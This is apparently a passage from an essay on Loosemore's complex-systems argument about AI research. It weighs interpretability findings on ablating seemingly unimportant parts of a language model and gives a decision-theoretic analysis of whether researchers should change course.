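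The pieces that seemed unimportant together contributed to the model's performance. Without them, the average probability of the correct token fell by about a fifth, from roughly 6.7% to 5.3%, and the model performed like one trained with slightly more than a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with the 10% that Gao and colleagues found after replacing a single layer of GPT-4, but they warn that such comparisons assume both models used their training with similar efficiency.

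They also searched for the most damaging way to turn down the supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 rounds, the model still produced partly sensible text, but after 160 its predictions bore almost no relation to the original model's. The most CB-like finding in this work is that a network can evidently depend on a balance among parts that look dispensable.

But such a balance can be understood. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a simple case in which two pieces push the output in opposite directions. Removing either one changes the result, but removing both does not. Once someone notices this, it is easy to see how each piece offsets the other. The team also used what it had learned to hand-edit the part of the model that predicts emotions, and it could foresee the results. Loosemore's "no relationship" claim therefore fails for at least that part, though one edit to a small model shows little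 about how widely the method will work.

On balance, these results favour neither extreme. Researchers cannot yet replace a language model with an account they understand without losing performance, so the complete cleaned-up version does not exist. They also have not isolated a small, meaningless ingredient on which everything else depends. All the measurements concern one kind of AI system, and they do not show whether human minds are organised in the same way.

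### Should researchers assume the worst?

Loosemore's advice to assume the worst is about what to do, so it depends on costs as well as probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the complex systems problem is real, *L* the loss researchers would avoid by changing course if it is, and *c* the cost of changing course. If they carry on as before, their expected loss is *pL*. Changing course therefore pays if

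*pL* > *c*

With *L* = 100 and *c* = 5, researchers should change only if *p* exceeds 0.05. If *p* is 0.2, the expected loss is 20 from carrying on and 5 from changing, so they should change. If *p* is 0.01, the expected loss from carrying on is only 1, so they should not.

This assumes that the new course, copying the human design, would work. If copying has only a one-in-five chance of success when the problem is real, it avoids a loss of 20 on average. The threshold for *p* then rises to 0.25.

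The CB example gives no value for *p*, and the argument needs one even if *L* is large, because any fixed loss multiplied by a small enough chance is small. Loosemore could avoid estimating *p* by treating "assume the worst" as a rule in its own right, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. If the only possibilities are that the problem is real or that it isn't, changing course is the better choice under this rule, because its worst outcome is 5 instead of 100.

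That verdict depends on which stories people consider. Suppose someone tells the opposite story, in which the mind's odd mechanisms are useless leftovers and researchers who copy them waste decades that a tidy design would have saved. The losses might then look like this:

| | The problem is real | Either method works | Copying leads nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Change course | 5 | 5 | 105 |

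The worst loss is now 100 for carrying on and 105 for changing, so the same rule recommends carrying on. Neither story had any evidence behind it, yet adding the second reversed the recommendation. Comparing expected losses gives less erratic recommendations, but it requires a probability for each story. If both have a probability of 0.1, the expected loss is 10 for carrying on and 15 for changing.

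Loosemore's best reply is that all researchers have to choose a method without knowing *p*. With the original figures, people who carry on with the usual methods are betting that it is below 0.05, and they have not measured it either. Anyone who agrees that intelligence probably involves some complexity, as Loosemore said Goertzel did, would need a good reason to be that confident. It would be unfair to demand proof from Loosemore and accept the usual approach without any.

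The reply shows that continuing as before also needs a defence, but it does not show that researchers should assume the worst. People who don't know *p* can avoid relying entirely on one guess, and a research field can support several methods at once.

Researchers also have more evidence for this choice than they did in 2008. The success of trained networks and the measurements of what is inside them both bear on *p*, even if they leave it uncertain. *L* has changed too. When Loosemore wrote, researchers who ignored him risked losing almost everything that AI might do. Existing methods have since produced systems that write programs and carry out tasks on their own, so what remains at risk is whatever those methods will never achieve. If that is worth 25 on the same scale, and changing course still means losing 5, *p* would have to exceed 0.2 to justify the change.
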